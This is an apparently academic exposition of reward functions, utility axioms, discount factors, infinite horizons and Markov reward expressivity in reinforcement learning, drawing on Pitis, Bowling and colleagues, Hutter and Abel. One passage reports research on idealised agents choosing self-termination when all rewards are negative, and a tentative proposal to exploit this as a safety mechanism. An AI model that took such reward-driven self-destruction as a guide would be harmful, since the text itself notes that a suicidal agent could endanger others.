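½(j·h) + ½(k·h′) ~ ½(j·h′) + ½(k·h).

Together with the four axioms and memorylessness, it does the same work as additivity. We can see why by calculating the difference between the two sides under an affine utility:

½ · (m(j) − m(k)) · (u(h) − u(h′)),

where m(j) is the product of the multipliers along j. The test therefore detects unequal multipliers. An ordinary discounted sum passes whenever j and k have the same length, since both then have the same power of γ. If any step can follow any other, passing the test for all single-step beginnings is exactly what turns the affine decomposition into an additive one with a single γ. Passing it for beginnings of unequal length too requires γ = 1.

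A memoryless traveller can fail the test. Let a sunny week have a reward of 1 and a multiplier of ½, and a rainy week a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1:

| Two weeks | Utility |
|---|---|
| sunny, sunny | 1 + ½·1 = 1.5 |
| sunny, rainy | 1 + ½·0 = 1 |
| rainy, sunny | 0 + 1·1 = 1 |
| rainy, rainy | 0 |

Two weeks with the same weather are worth 0.75 on average, and exactly one sunny week is worth 1. This traveller wants sun next week whatever the weather was this week, so they never need to remember this week's weather when choosing. They still prefer a guarantee of exactly one sunny week to a gamble in which either both weeks are sunny or neither is.

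The four axioms don't require a reasonable person to be indifferent, and people can have ordinary reasons to prefer either option. A farmer who would starve after two failed harvests in a row wants good and bad years to alternate. A student who must pass two exams to qualify for a job wants the results to match, since passing only one is no use.

A defender of sums can reply that the condition doesn't apply to the farmer, because the two beginnings end in different states. The barn is full after a good harvest and empty after a bad one. This is a good reply for the farmer, because the contents of the barn affect what can happen next. It is weaker for the student, because the second exam is equally hard whatever happened in the first, and the earlier result changes only what a pass is worth. We could add that result to the state, but the state would then contain something that isn't needed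 for prediction.

So indifference seems reasonable for someone who values each week independently of the others, such as a worker with savings who is paid by the week, but it isn't a requirement of rationality in general.

### The cliff

An owner who rejects additivity might still hope to manage with one discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a case in which this is impossible. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time and can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

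| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| from the high path, jump at once to the middle and then to the low path | 70 |
| walk one step on the high path, then do the same | 60 |
| stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| from the middle path, jump at once to the low path | 80 |
| walk one step on the middle path, then do the same | 70 |

Suppose a reward for each kind of step and a single γ below 1 could reproduce the table. One step on the high path followed by a route worth 70 is worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 70γ. Similarly, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10·(1 − γ), so staying on it forever would be better than staying on the high path forever. At γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path would be worth −20 and staying on the high path −30, but the table gives them values of 0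 and 50.

Separate multipliers solve the problem. A step on the high path gets a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5. One step there before a route worth 70 is worth 25 + 0.5·70 = 60, and staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875. One step there before a route worth 80 is worth 0.875·80 = 70, and staying there forever is worth 0.

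The utilities in the cliff example satisfy the four axioms and the three that Pitis adds for planning over time, so anyone who thinks a rational agent must use one γ needs another reason. This logical point doesn't depend on anyone having such preferences, and Pitis doesn't describe a situation in which a person would.

Pitis also proves that a fixed discount factor is good enough for an agent that finds the best policy. Let U*(s, a) be the true utility of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let U*(s′) be the best utility available from s′. For any γ below 1, the reward

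R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ·E[U*(s′)]

gives every state and action the right optimal value. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, this gives 60 − 0.9·70 = −3 for a step on the high path and 70 − 0.9·80 = −2 for a step on the middle path. The best policy is still to jump down to the low path at once.

But suppose a learner starts on the high path and hasn't discovered that it can reach the low one. It compares staying with moving permanently to the middle path. Under the fixed discount factor, staying is worth −30 and moving is worth −20, so it moves. Under the original utilities, staying is worth 50 and moving is worth −2, so it has made a mistake it can't undo. Most learners haven't found the best policy most of the time, and a reward that gets only that policy right can mislead them.

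### Measuring preferences by ratios

Bowling and colleagues bring these cases under one axiom by finding a way to compare strengths of preference without mentioning numbers. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), and so ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

The second equation compares the expected utilities of two lotteries, so we can state it as a preference: ½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C. If A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D, the same rearrangement gives

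1/(1+α)·A + α/(1+α)·D ~ 1/(1+α)·B + α/(1+α)·C.

Now let the first pair be x·A and x·B, and the second pair A and B themselves. The factor α is then the amount by which step x shrinks the difference between A and B, which Bowling and colleagues call γ(x). This gives their axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. For every step x and all lotteries A and B,

1/(1+γ(x))·(x·A) + γ(x)/(1+γ(x))·B ~ 1/(1+γ(x))·(x·B) + γ(x)/(1+γ(x))·A.

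For example, suppose x has a reward of 1 and γ(x) = ½, and A is worth 6 and B is worth 0. Then x·A is worth 4 and x·B is worth 1. The left side gives x·A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so its expected utility is 8/3. The right side is worth 2/3·1 + 1/3·6, which is also 8/3.

If γ(x) is 1, both probabilities are ½. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets A or B, and x has to come before one of the two. The axiom requires that they not care which one x comes before, even if A is far better than B.

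Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a utility with

u(ε) = 0 and u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)·u(h),

where each γ(x) is between 0 and 1, and one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The main step is to let A be a known history h and B the empty history. The axiom then becomes u(x·h) + γ(x)·u(ε) = u(x) + γ(x)·u(h), which is the required equation.

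The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Potential-based shaping is no exception, since it preserves only the best policies.

Bowling and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so any disagreement has to be about the premises rather than the deduction. The proof is only a few lines long because temporal γ-indifference is already close to the equation it leads to. The axiom is easier to assess than the equation because it concerns choices between gambles, so a person can decide whether to accept it without having numbers in mind.

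Different restrictions on γ(x) correspond to the earlier conditions, given the four axioms and steps that can follow one another in any order:

| Values of γ(x) | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|
| positive | memorylessness |
| positive or 0 | memorylessness with an exception for final steps |
| positive and the same for every step | memorylessness, plus indifference between good-good/bad-bad and good-bad/bad-good after any two single steps |
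| 1 for every step | additivity |

Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence with memorylessness for all multipliers of 0 or more, but their proof assumes positive multipliers. A multiplier of 0 needs the exception that Shakerinava and colleagues later introduced. For the usual discounted sum, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) and Shakerinava and colleagues both use a version of the axiom with the same γ at every step.

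The theorem also leads to a procedure for finding the rewards and multipliers. Bowling and colleagues ask for a ranking of the empty history, every single step, and every step repeated twice, then place each on a scale using break-even gambles. The reward for a step is its utility u(x), and its multiplier is u(x·x)/u(x) − 1. For the robot, this means nine short histories instead of a million long ones. If one step in the workshop is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5, the multiplier is ½. The formula fails for a step worth 0, such as one in the kitchen, so we would have to ask about a different continuation for that step.

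Small errors in the answers can matter a lot. Pitis notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%.

A designer who has found the rewards and multipliers must then send them to the agent. The designer can send both numbers at every step, or multiply each reward by all the earlier multipliers and send only the product. Bowling and colleagues adopt the second method for goals that belong to a designer. The agent then adds up the numbers it receives, as usual, but each number now depends on the earlier steps, so the designer has to keep track of the past for the agent.

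### What a critic can deny

The theorems assume **completeness**, which means that we can rank all lotteries over histories. Some histories are hard to rank even when we know everything in them. Pitis points out that it is unclear whether to judge a history only by what happened or also by what could have happened. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody. To judge this, we may need to know what the driver would have done if a lorry had appeared, and the history doesn't contain that.

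Pitis therefore ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, which leave all the uncertainty unresolved. But an agent only ever chooses between policies from the state it is in, so Pitis has to imagine the agent's designer choosing between starting states from behind a "veil of ignorance". Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to find out what anyone prefers at this level. Another option is to drop completeness. The economist Robert Aumann worked out a version of expected utility without it in 1962, but the proofs above rely on a single utility function that captures every comparison.

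**Continuity.** Denying this axiom changes the result less. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that we can still use expected utilities without continuity if we allow each utility to be a list of numbers. We compare these lists in dictionary order, so the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues combine this result with memorylessness and get the affine form again, with lists as rewards and matrices as multipliers.

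In their simplest case, one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any extra chance of it. The first number in the list tracks the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second tracks ordinary rewards. A plan with a 0.9% chance of disaster and no reward beats a plan with a 1% chance and an enormous reward. If the discounting is strong enough, there is still a best policy that depends only on the current state and uses no randomness. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice.

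**Independence.** The usual evidence against this axiom is that people violate it. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuing their goals is distinct from the goals themselves. This reply accounts for hasty mistakes, but people who give Allais's pair of answers are stating what they prefer, and some stand by their answers on reflection.

A better defence is to follow such a person's choices over time. Suppose we draw Allais's hundred tickets in two stages. The person first learns whether their ticket is one of the 66 that pay the same under both options, which is $2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it is one of the other 34, they choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. Someone who gives the common answers plans to take the certain money in the first problem and to gamble in the second. Yet once they know that their ticket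 is among the 34, the available prizes and chances are identical in the two problems, so the difference between their choices depends only on what the other 66 tickets would have paid.

Bowling and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *sequential consistency*. Under this condition, one plan for what to do after a history h is better than another exactly when it would be better if h had already happened. Independence implies sequential consistency, which they find much harder to reject than independence itself. If a critic objects that having run a risk is a fact about one's past that may properly affect what one wants now, then the history should include that risk, and the disagreement is about memorylessness.

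**Memorylessness.** Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable to assume that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it also contains everything needed to compare futures. The first doesn't imply the second, and the owner who wants both rooms checked is a counterexample.

Pitis, whose theory makes a similar assumption, suggests treating it as a constraint on design, since typical reinforcement learning agents see only the current state and so couldn't base their actions on the past. That may be a good reason to build an agent this way, but it doesn't change what the owner wants. Pitis also shows how to satisfy the condition by enlarging the state until it contains every fact about the past that affects the ranking of futures, and Haskell identifies the smallest sufficient addition. But the enlarged set of states can be infinite even if the original set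 was finite.

Bowling and colleagues' axiom limits the multiplier to at most 1. The four axioms and memorylessness don't imply this limit, and a higher multiplier can make sense. For example, someone who takes up the violin may come to care more about every later concert, enjoying the good ones more and finding the bad ones more painful. Taking up the violin is then a step with a multiplier above 1.

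Pitis reconstructs an argument by the economists Meyer and Epstein that a step's multiplier can't be above 1 if every sequence of steps has a utility and all utilities lie between two fixed bounds. If a step has a multiplier of 1.2, repeating it 20 times makes the difference in utility between two continuations about 38 times as large. With any multiplier above 1, enough repetitions would make the difference larger than the bounds allow.

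Pitis replies that some sequences can't happen, and that it makes no sense to demand a utility for them. A chess player doesn't need an opinion about a game in which White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares and then makes the same move forever. On the cliff, suppose that each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, but that half the time the agent trips and slides down to the middle path. From there it jumps to the low path, which is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay high satisfies

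U = 25 + 1.2·(½·U + ½·80),

so U = 182.5. The rewards along the high path would add up to infinity if the agent stayed there forever, but the probability of that is 0. The chance of tripping reduces the effective multiplier from 1.2 to 0.6, and the expected utility is finite.

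## Histories that never end or break off early

On the cliff, the chance of tripping keeps the expected sum of rewards finite. Without something like it, rewards that continue forever can add up to infinity, and the axioms don't settle what to do in that case. Bowling and colleagues state their axioms for finite histories. These cover a night of any finite number of steps, but the owner hasn't ranked nights that never end.

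Two owners can agree about every finite history and disagree about infinite ones without either violating an axiom. Suppose both count the steps a robot spends in the workshop, without discounting. One robot stays in the workshop forever, and another visits it every other step. The first owner prefers the robot that stays, because its count is higher from the second step on. The second owner is indifferent, because both robots spend infinitely many steps there.

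If the interaction has a known last step, weak assumptions about preferences are enough for planning. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) examines when there is a policy that is best after every history that can occur. A complete and transitive ranking doesn't guarantee such a policy by itself, but it does if it also satisfies half of the independence axiom. Under this half, if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any lottery C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportions. Switching to a better continuation therefore never makes the whole plan worse, so the agent can find the policy by working backwards from the last step.

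This condition holds for someone who judges any plan with a chance of disaster by that chance alone. They violate full independence, because two prizes of different value become equally good to them once each comes with the same chance of disaster. They still have a best policy, but no reward function represents their ranking.

### Comparing endless streams of reward

The usual way to handle endless histories is to give the steps weights with a finite sum, such as 1, γ, γ² and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any such weights if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and observations. The weights 1, ½, ⅓, … have an infinite sum, but raising each denominator to a power even slightly above 1 makes the sum finite. For weights with no finite sum, the proof instead requires an environment in which the expected value still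 to come shrinks to zero.

Discounting makes any two histories comparable by giving rewards in the distant future almost no weight. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 10 at every step forever, starting 44 steps from now.

Average reward has the opposite fault. It scores a history by the limit of the mean reward over its first n steps as n grows, so no finite stretch of the history affects the score. A robot that spends its first million steps in the wrong room and then works perfectly gets the same score as one that works perfectly from the start.

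Bowling and colleagues use a third rule, under which one policy is at least as good as another if there is some length N such that its lottery over n-step histories is at least as good for every n ≥ N. When rewards are undiscounted, a policy with a higher average reward always wins under this rule. If the averages are equal, early gains can decide which policy wins. For example, a robot that wastes a million steps loses to one that doesn't. Economists call a nearly identical rule the overtaking criterion.

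However, the rule leaves some pairs unranked. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives a simple case, in which an agent chooses between the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the same stream delayed by one step, with a payment of c for the delay. If c is ½, the totals are:

| Steps so far | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | ½, 2, 0, 2, … | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
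| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The lead changes at every step, so neither stream stays ahead. The same happens for any c between 0 and 2. The two streams have the same average reward, however large c is.

Jonsson's preferred criterion averages the differences in the last column. For a general c, the differences alternate between 2 − c and −c, so their average is 1 − c, and the agent should accept the delay if c is greater than 1. We get the same answer by discounting and letting γ approach 1. The original stream is worth D = 2/(1 − γ²) and the delayed one is worth c + γD. The difference is 2/(1 + γ) − c, which approaches 1 − c.

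With finitely many states and actions, this criterion ranks all policies that depend only on the current state, and one of them is always best. Jonsson proves that any complete ranking of those policies that meets his axioms must have the same best policies. The axioms include Koopmans's stationarity and a requirement that swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.

Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that compares all endless sequences of 0s and 1s, counts every improvement and ignores swaps. A designer who wants to count every improvement and treat all times equally therefore has to accept that any rule they can write down will leave some endless histories uncompared.

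Randomness can make the overtaking criterion fail in another way. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) describes a process in which the strategy most likely to reach a target by step t is the one most likely to take a certain action at step t − 1. The best time for that action gets later as the deadline does, so no strategy is optimal under the criterion.

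### Always better to wait

Giving every endless history its own utility removes the gaps in the ranking, but there may still be no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can act or wait at each step. The whole history is worth 1 − 1/t if the agent first acts at step t, and 0 if it never acts.

Acting at step 2 is worth ½, at step 3 it is worth ⅔, and at step 100 it is worth 0.99. Whatever step the agent picks, the next one is better. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. An agent that always waits for the better next step never acts, and gets 0.

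This agent never changes its preferences, unlike the agent with a two-step window, which also kept putting off a reward. But no plan is best, so it can only settle for one that is good enough, such as acting at step 100.

### Continuity

The cause is a jump in the utility. After the agent has waited for any number of steps, the utility can still turn out to be 0 or almost 1, depending on what the agent does later. A utility without such jumps is *continuous*, meaning that for every endless history and every positive tolerance, some finite beginning of the history fixes the utility to within that tolerance, whatever follows.

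Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous. If γ is 0.9 and each reward is between 0 and 1, all the rewards after step 66 together add less than 0.01 to the total.

In that example, 66 steps are enough for every history. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) note in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that, with finitely many possible steps, a continuous utility always has such a common length, which we can call H. Suppose it didn't, so that some histories of every length did not determine the utility to within the tolerance. Infinitely many of them would share a first step, because there are only finitely many first steps. Infinitely many of those would share a second step, and so on. These shared steps would form an endless history whose utility never settles to within the tolerance, which continuity forbids.

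We can now find a best policy. Let V be the lowest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds, and take a sequence of deterministic policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … whose expected utilities approach V. With finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many of these policies agree on the first action. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second action for every observation the agent might receive, and so on. Let π be the policy that takes the agreed action at each step.

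For any tolerance, π agrees for the first H steps with policies arbitrarily far along the sequence, so its expected utility is within that tolerance of theirs. The expected utility of π therefore equals V.

In the waiting example, πₖ could be the policy "act at step k". These policies wait longer as k increases, so their limit π waits forever. Its utility is 0 instead of 1 because the utility function isn't continuous.

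The argument also works only if the number of actions is finite. If an agent could name any positive whole number t at the first step and receive 1 − 1/t, its utility would be continuous, because the first step determines it, but there would be no best number.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. A utility that is 1 if the agent ever acts and 0 if it never does isn't continuous, yet acting at once is optimal. Yang and colleagues prove that if a utility is continuous, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a limited number of samples. This limit depends on the numbers of states and actions and the accuracy required, and can be calculated without knowing how the environment works. Their proof ignores everything after the first H steps and uses an existing method for tasks of fixed length.

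### Unbounded utilities

A continuous utility is also bounded if there are finitely many possibilities at each step. For some H, the first H steps determine the utility to within 1, and those steps can go in only finitely many ways. However, some natural utilities are unbounded, such as the number of steps a robot spends in the workshop before it first returns to the kitchen. For an agent like AIXI, which assigns positive probability to every computable environment, the expected utility of even a single policy may then be undefined.

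de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a lower bound on each of these probabilities. The utility depends only on what the agent perceives. It has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any target. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

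The proof relies on short programs being able to describe enormous numbers. Some environments compute a number M and then show the agent perceptions worth at least M. As programs get longer, the largest M grows faster than any computable function, while the lower bounds on the environments' probabilities shrink at a computable rate. For infinitely many of these environments, M is therefore larger than 1 divided by the environment's probability. Each of them contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total can't be finite. If there are also infinitely many large negative contributions, the sum is undefined.

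Gathering evidence doesn't help, because some of these environments reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. Choosing another policy doesn't help either, because those environments ignore the agent's actions.

de Blanc lists several ways out and suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest. It guarantees a finite expectation, at the price that improvements to an already excellent history can add very little. The agent could also consider fewer environments. Another option is to let the utility depend on more than perceptions, and de Blanc admits that the assumption he made here is questionable. It is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family instead of their family. The theorem doesn't cover Hibbard's model-based utilities for this reason, but that doesn't make their expectations finite. It has to be checked for each function.

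### When the predictions run out

So far, every history treated as endless has continued forever. AIXI's predictor also allows histories that stop. It combines the predictions of many programs, some of which print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes).

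The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. If ν is the predictor, the shortfall after history h is

L(h) = 1 − Σₒ ν(o | h).

For example, the predictor may give the kitchen a probability of 0.5 and the workshop 0.3, which leaves 0.2 assigned to neither. A predictor whose probabilities can sum to less than 1 is a *semimeasure*, and the shortfall is its semimeasure loss.

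Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. An agent chooses its next action after an observation, so if no observation comes, it never acts again. They prove that for an agent that adds up rewards, dying is equivalent to moving to a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which death changes the best policy. At each step the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but choosing 2 ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth

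½·1 + ¼·1 + ⅛·1 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses 2 has a probability of ½ of receiving the first reward, ¼ of receiving the second, and so on, so its policy is worth

½·½·2 + ¼·¼·2 + ⅛·⅛·2 + … = ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔.

Without the risk of death, always choosing 2 would be worth 2.

An agent that has to learn its risk of death also can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out considering it equally likely that every step is safe and that every step has a 50% chance of killing it. After surviving ten steps, it will put the odds in favour of safety at 1,024 to 1, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it actually follows, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still assign a high risk to actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff.

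### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward changes the agent's goal only if the agent can affect how long the interaction lasts, for example by dying. Suppose it can either stop now, for a total of 0, or continue, with a reward of 0 at each step before c is added. It prefers to stop if c = −1 and to continue if c = +1.

In Wyeth and Hutter's example, adding c to both rewards makes the policies worth 1 + c and (2 + c)/3:

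| Constant added | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 |

Below −½, the agent prefers the policy that will probably kill it soon. In the last row, every reward is negative, so dying early mainly avoids further losses.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are at least 0 and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one. An agent that avoids these actions when its rewards range from 0 to 1 will therefore take them if the rewards are shifted to a range just below 0.

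Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that such a shift leaves the best policies unchanged if the environment's probabilities always add up to 1. The death reading violates this condition, and it sets the reward for being dead to 0 even though nobody chose that number. A designer can avoid this by including death as an explicit state with its own reward. Adding c to every reward, including that one, then raises every history's total by the same amount.

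This fits the Markov Reward Theorem, which lets the designer rescale rewards but not shift them. Since the empty history has a utility of 0, a positive reward means that the step is better than nothing happening, and anyone who ranks histories of different lengths has already made that comparison.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could be used in AI safety to make an AI system destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. The agent would also need a way to destroy itself without harming anyone else. Their theorems concern idealised agents and don't show that a trained system would behave this way.

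### Treating the shortfall as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. On this view, the missing 0.2 in the kitchen and workshop example is probability the predictor has not assigned, so the true probability of the kitchen could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

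To choose under this kind of ignorance, they use the Choquet integral. For their predictors and any bounded utility, it equals the lowest expected utility among all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the predictor does. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome that could still follow.

Suppose the kitchen is worth 10 and the workshop 4. The worst case puts the missing 0.2 on the workshop, which gives 0.5·10 + 0.5·4 = 7. We can also calculate this without considering any other distributions, by using the general formula for a utility that is never negative:

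∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

The utility is certain to be at least 4, which contributes 4. The predictor guarantees only a probability of 0.5 that it is higher, which contributes 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3.

Other treatments of the missing probability give different answers:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| death, worth 0 | 6.2 |
| worst continuation | 7 |
| rescale 0.5 and 0.3 so that they add up to 1 | 7.75 |

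The Choquet integral equals the ordinary sum of rewards received before death if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one of them is 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

The example with rewards of 1 and 2 doesn't meet this condition. If the predictions run out there, the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1. The worst-case value W of always choosing 2 then satisfies

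W = ½·(½·2 + ½·W) + ½·1,

so W = 4/3. Always choosing 1 is still worth 1, so the ranking of the two policies reverses. Even in the worst case, an agent that takes the risk ends up with what the cautious policy would have given it anyway. Adding a constant to every reward no longer matters either, because it raises the worst continuation along with all the others.

The Choquet integral also makes the value easier to approximate. If a program can approximate both the predictor's probabilities and a continuous, nonnegative utility from below, it can produce rising lower bounds that converge to the worst-case value, though it may never determine how close they are. The bounds rise because the program finds more of the predictor's probability as it runs, and moving that probability from the worst continuation to a real one can only raise the value. Under the death reading, this method fails if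 rewards can be negative, because moving probability from death to a continuation with negative rewards can lower the value.

Wyeth and Hutter caution that their result doesn't directly improve on what was known about approximating AIXI. For the ordinary reward sum, a program can already find a nearly optimal policy in the limit, meaning it may revise its answer but eventually settles on a correct one. This depends on how the sum is defined. An older definition counts the rewards up to step m only if the agent survives to step m, and then lets m grow. Always choosing 2 would then be worth 0, because the agent almost certainly dies at some point and loses all the reward it had collected. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that even approximating AIXI is harder under this definition.

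Wyeth and Hutter leave open why an ignorant agent should assume the worst. They suggest looking instead for a justified way to rescale the probabilities, but know of no standard method, let alone one that keeps the value approximable from below. The death reading also allows preferences that the worst-case reading excludes. An owner who assigns utilities to histories that break off can rate an early end above a long and miserable continuation. The Choquet integral can't represent this preference, because it values every break at the worst that could have followed.

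## Goals that depend on the past, and adding memory to the state

The owner who wants both rooms checked has a goal that no per-step reward can express. A two-step night is enough to prove this. The robot spends each step in room A or room B, and AB means a night spent first in A and then in B. The owner assigns a utility of 1 to AB and BA, and 0 to AA and BB.

Suppose we try to reproduce these utilities with one reward for each room at each step, r₁ for the first step and r₂ for the second. Whatever numbers we choose,

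[r₁(A) + r₂(B)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(A)] = [r₁(A) + r₂(A)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(B)],

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The left side is the total for AB and BA, which should be 2, and the right side is the total for AA and BB, which should be 0. Discounting doesn't help, because r₂ can already include any discount factor. Changing the utilities doesn't help either, as long as AB and BA are both better than AA and BB. The goal fails the additivity test for the same reason as the traveller who wanted exactly one sunny week.

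Rewarding moves instead of rooms, with 1 for each change of room, works for two steps but not for four. On a night that starts in A, the histories AAAB and ABAA should be worth 1 each, or 2 together, while AAAA and ABAB should be worth 0 and 1, or 1 together. But the two pairs contain the same moves at the same times, so any reward for moves gives both pairs the same total.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

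Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this problem in general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice knows the environment, including its states and discount factor, and looks for a Markov reward that conveys her task to Bob. Her task can take three forms:

| Form of the task | What Alice specifies | What the reward must achieve |
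|---|---|---|
| acceptable policies | which policies are good enough | all acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse |
| ordering of policies | which policies are better than or equal to which others | the policies' values follow her ordering |
| ordering of trajectories | the same for sequences of N states and actions | the trajectories' returns follow her ordering |

The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A policy's value is its expected return from the starting state. Alice may leave some pairs unranked.

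Abel and colleagues prove that, for each form, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. They use one example for all three, an environment with two states and two actions in which Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. This is the two-room goal with actions in place of rooms. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

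Abel and Ho later restated the result as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by rewarding the actions she accepts.

### Two ways to fail

The tasks in the 2021 paper are inexpressible for two different reasons. In the *steady-state* example, the agent starts in the left of two states, and one of its actions keeps it there. Alice accepts only the policy that takes this action on the left and the other action on the right. An agent following this policy never reaches the right-hand state, so it behaves the same as an agent that would have chosen differently there. The two policies therefore earn the same rewards, whatever the reward function.

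Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories they produce. Alice's task violates this assumption by ranking one policy above another, even though both always produce the same history. This limitation is minor if Alice only cares about what happens, but it matters more if she also cares about what Bob would have done, as in the earlier case of the driver on the blind bend.

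The *entailment* example is the task of choosing a different action in each of two states. Here the policies do produce different histories, but whether an action is desirable in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. With a Markov reward, an action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes in the other. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes at least one unacceptable policy optimal too.

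Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates temporal γ-indifference. In terms of the two rooms, their axiom requires, for any first step x,

u(x·B) − u(x·A) = γ(x)·[u(B) − u(A)],

where γ(x) is never negative. After a first step in A, the owner prefers B, so u(B) must be greater than u(A). After a first step in B, the owner prefers A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). A multiplier of −1 after B would fit all four utilities, but planning with the Bellman equation requires multipliers that aren't negative.

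### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice doesn't have to guess whether her task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists. For each policy, it first calculates ρ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's value is then

V = Σ ρ(s, a)·r(s, a),

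where the sum runs over all states and actions. Since ρ doesn't depend on the reward, the value is linear in the unknown numbers r(s, a). The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal values, and all others to be worse by at least ε. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If ε can't be positive, the task is inexpressible.

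For the two rooms, the constraints include V(AB) ≥ V(AA) + ε and V(BA) ≥ V(BB) + ε. Adding them and cancelling the rewards leaves 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive.

The algorithm only needs to compare each acceptable policy with its unacceptable neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state. This works because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, making these improvements from an acceptable policy would at some point require switching to one of its unacceptable neighbours, but the constraints make every such neighbour worse. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state.

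The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that the rewards can be any numbers. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward can produce a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments. Such a reward may not exist even if each environment has a suitable one, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will face.

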